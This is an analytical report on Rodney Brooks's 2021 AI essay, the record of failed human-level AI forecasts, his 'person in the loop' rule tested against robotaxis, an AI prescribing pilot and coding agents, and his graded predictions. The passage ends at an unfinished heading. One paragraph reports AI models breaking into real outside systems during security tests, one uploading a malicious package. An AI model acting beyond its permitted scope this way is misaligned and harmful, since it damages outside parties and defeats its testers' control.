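# Rodney Brooks's 2021 essay "An Inconvenient Truth About AI" and his record of predictions

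## What did the 2021 essay say, and was its history right?

*An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021) is a short essay on artificial intelligence by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum put it online at the end of September 2021 and printed it in the October issue as "A Human in the Loop". Brooks recalls earlier waves of optimism about machines with human-level intelligence, and argues that nearly every AI system that succeeds in practice has a person helping it or does little damage when it goes wrong. The essay shows what a well-placed sceptic thought about a year before the company OpenAI released ChatGPT and made large language models famous. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

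Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and was founding director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). He also co-founded three robot companies: iRobot in 1990, Rethink Robotics in 2008 and later Robust.AI. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. The first review came in 2019, and the eighth is *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

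### The argument of the essay

Brooks divides the history of AI into three ages. In the first, in the 1960s, researchers built programs that reasoned logically with symbols, and they often forecast that human-level machines were ten years away. The second, in the 1980s, brought expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), a revival of neural networks, and new forecasts that humans would soon lose their lead in intelligence. The third began in the early 2000s with better methods for solving logic problems and for mapping a place as a robot moves through it. Progress sped up in the 2010s, when neural networks began to learn from very large data sets.

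Brooks then makes his central claim, that "just about every successful deployment of AI" has one of two "expedients": a person somewhere in the loop, or failures that do very little harm. A person in the loop approves, corrects or fills in for the system while it is in use, and Brooks counts the user as one. The rest of this report calls this claim the "deployment rule".

His first two examples come from iRobot. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that the company launched in 2002, could at worst miss a patch of floor. The bomb-disposal robots that iRobot began sending to Afghanistan the same year could get someone killed, so a soldier always supervised them. Software that picks advertisements runs unattended because a silly advertisement hurts nobody, and people using a search engine can skip the bad results. The self-driving systems then on sale in ordinary cars were all "Level 2", which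 means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. Some drivers stopped watching, and people died. Brooks also cites face recognition as a technology that failed without an attentive human, because police arrested the wrong people based on bad matches. Smart speaker users help the device, often without noticing, by learning which phrasings it can handle.

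Most of these examples are hard to dispute. The rule is also loose, because a user glancing down a list of search results is enough to satisfy it. The next section covers how much it excludes.

The essay's subtitle makes a different claim, that "AI won't surpass human intelligence anytime soon." Brooks barely argues for this in the body and gives no date or probability. It also doesn't follow from the deployment rule, because the need to supervise products in 2021 is little evidence of what laboratories will have built by 2031. The only support for the subtitle is the opening history, in which experts twice wrongly thought the goal was near.

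Brooks discusses his own timescale in a separate blog post, *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in 2020 judging by a remark about the Wright brothers. He reports that he usually predicts a wait "ten or twenty times longer" than the next most pessimistic expert in a survey. In his analogy with flight, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, got AI off the ground as the petrol engine did aircraft. Human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and no improvement to aircraft over the next hundred years will reach it. Somebody has to invent rockets, and Brooks does not say when that will happen. He admits that he held the belief first and found the analogy afterwards. In a 2014 essay quoted by Wei (2014) in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, he went further than the 2021 essay's subtitle, calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred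 years".

### What the early researchers actually forecast

Brooks's account of failed AI forecasts starts in the 1960s, but the most famous set is older. Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh in November 1957, written with Allen Newell, his partner in some of the first AI programs. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the predictions in full. The chess prediction came true only after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

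When a philosopher asked Simon for the reference, he replied in an email, preserved in Rapaport and Simon (1998), that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. That is too generous, because the predictions had a ten-year limit, though Simon and Newell were better at predicting what computers would do than when they would do it.

None of the four is a forecast of human-level AI. The best guide to those forecasts is *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016). Muehlhauser tracked down many of the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the table lists the main forecasts he quotes. Marvin Minsky was a founder of AI research at MIT, and I. J. Good was a British mathematician who expected an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines.

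| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Machines handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind | "a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | roughly 13 to 30 years |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 20 years |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass humans in general intelligence | "within our lifetime" |
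| 1962 | Good | Intelligence explosion | 1978 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of AI "substantially solved" | a generation |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Life magazine | A machine with average human intelligence | 3 to 8 years |

"Ten years away" understates the timelines in these statements. The ones people stood by range from about 13 years to a lifetime. The closest to ten years comes second-hand from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

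The two forecasts that writers quote most often, Simon's "any work" and Minsky's three to eight years, both need care. Mind Matters (2024), for example, repeats both without comment and dates Simon's to 1965. Muehlhauser traces Simon's sentence to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI at all, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This reading seems generous, because comparative advantage concerns which worker is relatively cheaper at a task, and people can keep it even when machines are able to do everything. Simon's technical claim is therefore as bold as the usual quotation suggests.

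The Minsky quotation is much weaker evidence. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article it comes from, by the journalist Brad Darrach, misspells the name of the robot it describes and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's signed statement of 1967 is not in doubt, and it is enough to show that he was wrong, because a generation later, in the 1990s, nobody thought the problem of AI was substantially solved.

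Brooks is right that leading researchers made confident forecasts that failed, but these men were a small and unusually vocal part of the field. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. Of these, 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that, so the largest group gave an answer that was not yet wrong when Brooks wrote. The survey may understate the optimism of 1965, because optimism had begun to fade by 1972. But there were doubters earlier too. In a 1961 discussion, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a different type of computer altogether, and John Pierce of Bell Labs told McCarthy that he was "not at all converted".

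### The 1980s, and a count of the forecasts

The second wave fits the essay's story less well. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems as products. One such system configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. The collection of forecasts he used includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three are extrapolations from computing power with no apparent link to expert systems. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues about inflated expectations.

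Brooks's own writing from the time supports the same conclusion. *AI: Great Expectations* (Brooks, 1988), a column for a manufacturing magazine, describes how hopes for expert systems in industry collapsed, as business plans for factory robots had before them. It does not mention a deadline for human-level intelligence. Brooks also mocks two older forecasts. In 1949, Edmund Berkeley predicted machines that would serve as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In 1962, a Stanford professor supposedly said that programming would be obsolete within a year, because people would talk to neural networks in English.

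When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he went back to the paper by the professor, Bernard Widrow. Widrow had in fact written of a machine that people would teach "with the language of men", and had set no such deadline in the passage Brooks found. Brooks pleaded "guilty to overstating" it. He also granted that machines now take dictation, translate, and write programs on request, but maintained that nobody in 1949 or 1962 had good grounds to expect this. Both points seem right. The episode also shows how retelling can exaggerate an old forecast, even when the person retelling it was close to the events.

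*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to count such forecasts. Among 257 predictions about AI, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level machines. Fifteen of those dates had already passed. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 put the event 16 to 25 years ahead, and they reported that non-expert forecasts and failed forecasts followed much the same pattern.

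The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a date and not whether that person was an expert. Brooks himself was in the data on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
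|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are thin, but people who had set out to build human-level AI, along with futurists, seem to have been the most prone to predicting it was about two decades away. The tendency was much weaker among AI researchers at large. Only five forecasts in the later, cleaned-up collection were made before 1971 by the field's first scientists, which is too few to establish a general historical pattern.

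### From past failures to the present

Brooks uses past predictions to judge present ones most openly in his January 2025 scorecard. Brooks (2025) writes that "breathless predictions" about the end of human work have come "for seven decades in a row", each time from people who thought they had found the secret of intelligence and only had to scale it up. He mocks the reply that this time is different. He recalls that after IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, doctors and health executives asked him about the future of medicine. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would be better within five years. Brooks answers that the world now needs more radiologists than ever.

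The argument behind the joke dates from a 2017 essay on seven common errors in predicting AI. Brooks (2017) distinguishes performance, doing well at one observed task, from competence, the general ability that people infer from it. The inference works for humans. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far it flies, and whether a three-month-old could play. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption and answer none of those questions, but people who saw the caption credited the program with the general ability too. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes a later version as the first of Brooks's "Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence": people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general competence, and usually far too high.

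This supports Brooks's case better than the list of failures does, because it explains them by how human observers judge machines, and the observers have not changed. But the size of their error depends on the machine, and today's chatbots answer the Frisbee questions easily.

Brooks raised this difficulty himself in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, published in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He listed about thirty technologies that had each "heralded the imminence of human level intelligence", from the search algorithms of the 1960s to the self-driving cars of 1987, 1997 and 2007. He then questioned his own skepticism. If this was hype cycle n, he would have been right to discount the previous n−1, but he asked whether he was "just pattern matching" or just a grumpy old man, and answered "Perhaps."

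In the same month the economist Bryan Caplan answered that question about himself. In *AI Bet!*, he had argued purely from the record that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise, so AI probably did too. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labour economics exam, and he bet that no AI would get A's on five of six such exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, though he did not yet concede the bet. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf," he also said, as quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *On overexcitable children*.

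Brooks could fairly reply that an exam is a performance, and that an AI that earns an A need not have all the other abilities we expect of a student who earns one. Caplan's exam shows what can happen to a forecaster who relies on the track record alone, though it does not show that human-level AI was near. The economist Robin Hanson deliberately relies on the track record alone in his Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. He counts four cycles of boom and bust in enthusiasm for automation since 1900, expects this one to end like the others, and says he does not need to follow the technical details.

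Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, and until it does, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, whether the machine is two years off or three hundred. The failed forecasts alone therefore do little to distinguish a short wait from a long one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the wait. If we know only that something has failed to happen n years running, the rule puts the chance that it happens within the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). Brooks's essay appeared 65 years after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI began as a field. With n = 65, the formula gives about a 23 per cent chance within the following 20 years, and even odds within 66. A sceptic who expects the wait to last centuries therefore needs other evidence. These figures are too crude to plan by, since the rule treats all years as alike and AI research in 2021 was nothing like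 AI research in 1960.

The failures do show that insiders' confidence is poor evidence of a date, and that a striking demonstration is poor evidence of general ability. That widens the range of plausible dates at both ends. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which managers can schedule, from progress that depends on unpredictable insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Brooks made a similar point in his 2017 essay, where he wrote that deep learning was thirty years in the making, that it was "an isolated event" no one saw coming, and that no law fixes how often such events occur. He meant this as a warning against assuming smooth upward progress, but it is an equally good reason not to assume a long plateau.

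AI sometimes advances faster than forecast. Levermore (2023) compared progress with experts' expectations from a 2016 survey and judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

The early sceptic who looks best in hindsight is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965 there was hardly any record to argue from, so he went through the methods of the day and explained why they would stall. Muehlhauser finds the critique "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", but notes that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s.

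## Does successful AI still need a person in the loop or a low cost of failure?

Brooks's deployment rule says that "just about every" successful AI system has a person in the loop or a "very low" cost of failure. The rule allows for exceptions, so one counterexample would not refute it, but a whole class of them would.

Brooks has restated the rule several times since 2021, at different strengths. In March 2023 he wrote the heading "Always a person in the loop in successful AI Systems" above a paragraph that claims this only for "many" applications. His examples include machine translation, where readers adapt to mistakes as they would to a child's, and hospital delivery robots, which have an unseen operator in a control room. Two other examples are weak. Brooks wrote that a chess expert working with an engine beats any engine alone, which was doubtful by 2023, when engines were so strong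 that a human partner had little to add. He also included computer-generated art because "the eye of the beholder always belongs to a human", but that is true of any picture.

A year later, Brooks changed "always" to "most". He wrote in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that most successful deployments have a human in the loop, "perhaps the person they are helping", and left out the low cost of failure. As a result, the Roomba, an example of low-cost failure in 2021, became an example of a person in the loop in 2024, because the owner can pick it up by the handle and move it. A Newsweek interview, reproduced in Robust AI's *The Myth Buster*, returns to saying that humans are "always" in the loop with language models, though that is the journalist's paraphrase. The 2021 wording is the best one to test because it is broad and makes clear what would count as an exception.

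### Who counts as a person in the loop?

Four quite different jobs can go by this name.

| Role | When the person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Before each action takes effect | A doctor who signs every prescription |
| Helper on call | When the system sends a request | Remote staff for driverless cars |
| User | On seeing the output | Someone choosing among search results |
| Auditor | After the action has taken effect | A doctor who reviews a sample of last week's prescriptions |

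An approver can in principle stop every error. A helper on call can stop only the errors that the system flags, and a user can stop only those that the user recognises. An auditor acts after an error has already affected a patient or passenger, and can only keep it from happening again. A person in the loop acts while the system is in use, so an auditor does not count as one.

If any user counts as a person in the loop, the rule is very hard to refute, because almost every product has users. A real counterexample would have to be a type of system that stays in commercial use even though its mistakes can badly hurt people and nobody is in a position to catch them in time.

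The essay put all the self-driving systems in production cars at Level 2, which missed one possible exception. In March 2021 Honda began leasing a Level 3 version of its Legend saloon in Japan. In slow motorway traffic, the driver could look away from the road until the car signalled them to take over. Honda made just 100 of the cars, so the error is small. Waymo, Google's sister company, is a harder case. From October 2020 it sold the public rides near Phoenix in cars with nobody at the wheel. Those cars were never for sale, so they do not contradict Brooks's claim about production cars, but they were a commercial AI service in which a mistake could kill someone. Whether the service was an exception to his rule depends on whether the work of Waymo's remote staff counts as keeping a person in the loop.

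### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo explained the system in *Fleet response* (2024) and, in more detail, in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, whose office published it. When the driving software encounters something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it sends a question to a pool of human agents. An agent with the right certificate sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent might answer that the cones close the left lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

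Meanwhile, the software stays in control and keeps updating its view of the road. According to the letter, the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. If advice arrives, the software checks it against the current scene and can reject it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool. Agents cannot steer, but specially trained staff have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, which Waymo had never used outside training.

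The newsletter Changing Lanes compares this to air traffic control. Some other companies do let staff drive cars remotely. Tesla, for example, told Markey's office that its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

Waymo's agents therefore help only with questions that can wait a few seconds. According to the letter, the requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. If a child runs into the road, the software has to respond without help. Failure does the most harm in such emergencies, and neither half of Brooks's rule covers them. Waymo reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Remote advice may have helped by keeping cars out of confusing situations, but it cannot account for most of that record. The service works mainly because its dangerous failures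 are rare, and Brooks's rule doesn't include that way of succeeding.

### How often do people step in?

Brooks has given two estimates of how often robotaxis get remote help. In 2024 he wrote that remote staff were helping San Francisco's robotaxis "every couple of minutes". In his January 2026 scorecard, he wrote that help is "believed to be every few miles", without saying who believes it. The second figure resembles one the New York Times had reported for Cruise, a competing robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down. Cruise's chief executive replied that its cars requested help every 2.5 to 5 miles but did not always get it.

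*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he wrote to refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does disclose its staffing, with about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that together drive over four million miles a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats this staffing level as an important clue to how often the cars need help.

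The numbers come to about 340 miles of driving for each hour that an agent is on duty. If every car needed help every three miles, each agent would have to handle a request about every 30 seconds, day and night, which is just about possible if each exchange lasts only seconds. If every car needed help every two minutes, it would travel only half a mile between requests at an average of 15 miles an hour, and each agent would face a new request every five seconds, which is not possible. So Brooks's two-minute estimate, if he meant each car, cannot describe Waymo in 2026, and the three-mile estimate is close to the upper limit. The two-minute estimate may have been nearer the truth when he made it, since Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen. The staffing figures limit only how often agents give help, and the cars may well send requests more often than that.

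*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which Brooks wrote in July 2026, describes "three separate crews of humans" behind each Waymo: customer service staff, the remote agents, and gig workers who use an app called Honk to find cars that need, for example, someone to shut a door. These people matter to Waymo's costs, because a taxi driver would do the same jobs for no extra pay, but they are a poor argument about autonomy. A lift with a jammed door also needs someone to visit, and nobody says that it has a person in the loop. Brooks contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots of his own company, Robust.AI, which have no remote operators and "just work". He adds that anyone nearby can grab one and redirect it, which is also a person in the loop by the standard he applied to the Roomba.

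### When the helper on call fails

A helper on call is only useful if the car sends a request and the helper answers correctly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in which the helper answered wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan a request to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

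Markey's office fairly cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. The office also wonders whether the agent lacked a US driving licence. That seems less likely given the location, because the staff the senator is worried about on this point are in the Philippines. The car had stopped correctly by itself, and the person in the loop made things worse.

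The other problem is that software cannot request help with a danger it does not recognise. Brooks encountered this outside his house in November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a pallet whose load stuck out beyond the side of the truck, and a Waymo kept trying to squeeze past. Brooks walked at the car three times to make it back off. Eventually it turned round, and he inferred that a remote agent had directed it. If he is right, the agent helped only after Brooks had prevented a possible accident.

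### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution Waymo introduced when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told city supervisors at a hearing that the cars managed well early on. By evening the requests had overloaded the staff, and waiting cars were blocking junctions. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to clear if staff deal with each car separately.

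According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. A summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority, describes these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a misreading, since Brooks puts the number of Waymos on the road at perhaps 1,000. The summary also records at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymos in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

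Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That supports Brooks, because the service depended on people and had too few of them. But Waymo's remedy was to send the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which means relying less on people. Brooks calls the confirmation check a debugging feature and thinks Waymo should have dealt with the need for it before deploying so many cars.

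The power cut also shows a weakness in the idea of a low cost of failure. A robotaxi that is unsure stops and waits, which is only a nuisance when one car does it. But when hundreds stop for the same reason and need the same few dozen people to release them, they can hold up an ambulance.

People also disagree about whether these cars are "Level 4", meaning that they drive themselves within set limits and never need a human to take over. Brooks says that a car that relies on remote help falls short of Level 4. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 for tens of seconds whenever it requests help. The official definition, as the NTSB summarises it, requires the system to manage its own failures and come to a safe stop. A car that stops safely and waits for advice seems to meet this definition, though the case is weaker if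 it stops in front of a fire engine.

Waymo has still kept growing. By August 2026 it was putting cars in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November, California banned its cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide. That week it also recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

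### Prescriptions in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah reduces physicians' review of an AI system's prescriptions on a published schedule. The state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets a system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

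So the doctor at first approves prescriptions and later only audits them. After patient 100, a wrong prescription can reach a patient before any doctor sees it, and after patient 500 a doctor may never see it. The patient is still a user, but unlike someone choosing among search results, a person with acne usually can't tell whether the treatment is the right one. The later stages of the pilot therefore have to rely on the other half of Brooks's rule, that failures do little harm. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, where a typical mistake would be a cream that irritates or does nothing.

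If a reviewer finds no serious errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A clean record on 100 patients is compatible with up to about 3 serious errors per hundred, and a clean record on 500 with up to about 6 per thousand. Those limits may be acceptable for acne cream but would not be for a blood thinner. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Some of these medicines presumably carry higher stakes, but a renewal repeats a choice that a clinician has already made. The acne pilot's design follows Brooks's rule closely, but the pilot is two months old, which is too new to count as a success.

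### Can an automatic check replace the person?

Software agents often rely on a program, rather than a person, to catch mistakes. A coding agent writes a change, runs tests, and tries again if any fail, perhaps many times before a person looks at the result. Brooks's 2023 essay described an older arrangement, in which a programmer asked a model for ideas and did the rest. He wrote that in this case "unreliable advice is better than no advice". By January 2026 he saw "real progress" in coding assistants. He credited it to "boxing in", his phrase for restricting what an AI system may say or do so that people can rely on it, but he did not add boxing in to the deployment rule.

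AI work that is checked by automatic tests could fit under the low cost of failure, since a rejected attempt wastes only computer time. This explanation covers mathematical proofs almost completely. A proof-checking program such as Lean verifies every step, so it can certify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

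Ordinary tests are weaker, because they cover only the cases that someone thought of. Checking reduces the number of failures but not the harm from each one, which could be large in a hospital's software. That makes checking a third condition for success, separate from Brooks's two. Robotaxis now use automated checks too. Waymo (2026) describes a separate AI-based system on board that compares every path the driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks the ones that fail. No human could approve paths that quickly. Brooks's original rule would still hold if the engineers who wrote the checks counted as people in the loop, but then every computer program would have a person in the loop.

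An automatic check also covers only what its designers chose to check, and they can be wrong about what a system's actions will affect. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. These were tests rather than products in use, so they are not exceptions to Brooks's rule. They support his caution, because the testers had good reason to expect that a failure would do little harm, and they were wrong.

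## How does Brooks grade the predictions of 2018, and is the grading fair?

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after somebody has shown that it works. He puts his forecasts in three tables, one on self-driving cars, one on robotics, AI and machine learning, and one on human spaceflight. The tables have 43 rows but 53 dates, because some rows give one date for a laboratory demonstration and another for a product. The grades do not cover the forecasts for the years to 2036 that Brooks (2025) made in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

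The dates come in three forms. "NET 2032" means no earlier than 2032, "BY 2027" means no later than 2027, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which Brooks defines as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some rows combine a NET and a BY date to make a window.

Brooks colours each date once he can judge it. Green means accurate, red means too pessimistic (the event came sooner than he said), and blue means too optimistic. A BY date turns green if the event happens in time. A NET date turns green if its year arrives and the event has not happened, and it stays correct even if the event never happens. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, said he might recolour such dates a paler blue if years passed without the event. By January 2023 he had done this once, for a freeway lane open only to driverless cars.

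In January 2025 Brooks added a grade called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened much sooner than he predicted, but that fall short of what companies had promised, usually because people are quietly helping the machine. In July 2026 he openly stated his motive: "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions."

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) counted 14 accurate predictions and one that was too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that the predictions had held up well, though "overall I was a little too optimistic". In late July 2026 he retired the long tables. He graded seven dates early because he thought their outcome was already certain, and left 19 open, five of them NIML ("not in my lifetime").

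Brooks's prediction about electric cars was one of his better ones. He said they would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, and people called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent. He also doubled SpaceX's estimate of the time needed to land cargo on Mars, and even that was too optimistic.

### The robotaxi that stops anywhere

One prediction is for robotaxis that pick up and drop off passengers wherever they like in a big American city, or at least in part of one. Brooks dated it NET ("no earlier than") 2032. When he published his January 2024 scorecard, Cruise's robotaxis were off the road, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said that sceptics may have felt "ultimately validated". A year later Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his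 date. The prediction is now his main example of hemming and hawing.

He gives two reasons for not calling it a plain miss. The first is that Waymo's cars get advice from remote staff. Critics say he changed his criteria after the fact, but in January 2019, years before Waymo's service in San Francisco, he noted beside another robotaxi row that driverless means no human driver "in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". That wording does not clearly rule out staff who advise a car without steering it. Brooks also applied the rule unevenly at first, because he did not know how often Cruise's staff helped its cars. In January 2023 he described his rides with Cruise as "truly driverless". He withdrew that after the New York Times reported how frequent the help was, and said he was embarrassed that the company had fooled him.

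His other reason is better, because it rests on the wording of the 2018 prediction. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and reports that the car chooses where to collect him and rarely stops right at his house. That falls short of the service described in the prediction. Still, by 2024 a member of the public could summon an empty car in a major city and ride to within a short walk of most places, which few people who read "NET 2032" in 2018 would have expected so soon. A neutral judge would probably have marked the prediction too pessimistic, with a note about the stops. Brooks seems to regard the matter as closed. In July 2026 he counted six dated car forecasts still open between 2031 and 2045, and that total is correct only if it excludes the 2032 one.

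### Fifty cities

Brooks also predicted that robotaxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026, 18 months before the deadline, he graded this prediction as correct. He relaxed the test to count services with remote help, but still excluded cars with a safety driver in a front seat. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have had to expand from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

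Brooks is almost certain to be right, because even if Waymo beats its plan for 2026, it would still need dozens more cities by the end of 2027. He also notes that Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

Brooks was generous to relax the test by allowing remote help, since this made the prediction easier to prove wrong. He was also inconsistent, because the same allowance would remove his first reason for not counting the NET 2032 prediction as a miss. He has been strict about remote help only where allowing it could make his prediction a miss.

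### The next big thing

In the AI table, Brooks predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" that went "beyond deep learning", no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers. In January 2024 he claimed victory, because large language models had become the next big thing during 2023 and *Attention Is All You Need*, the key paper that introduced their transformer design, had appeared in 2017. He admitted to some luck with the years.

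The prediction's timing was good. The part about existing papers was safer than it sounds, because AI researchers work on thousands of ideas at once and almost any success will have earlier papers behind it. The problem is the phrase "beyond deep learning". A commenter called sashank_1509, in the Hacker News thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), called the claim "clearly false" because an LLM is deep learning on a larger scale. Brooks's own explanation in January 2026 supports this objection, since he said that LLMs are built on the same kind of network as deep learning, with many more layers.

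His earlier comments on the row are more awkward for him. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates, "all coming out of the now tradition of deep learning", and concluded that there was still nothing "completely new". He therefore counted descent from deep learning against a candidate in 2022, but not two years later. The best defence is his January 2023 argument that ChatGPT contains a good deal more machinery than a plain deep network. He is right about that, but most of ChatGPT's ability comes from the network.

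The neighbouring rows make the problem clearer. Brooks also predicted that academics would grumble about the limits of deep learning, that by 2020 the popular press would start to say its era was over, and that investors would want something more. He scored well on these predictions because they are mostly about what people would say. He marked the one about the popular press as fulfilled partly because The Economist had reported on AI's limitations. But together the predictions suggest that deep learning was about to stall, and it instead went on to produce the field's biggest success.

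### The agent that remembers

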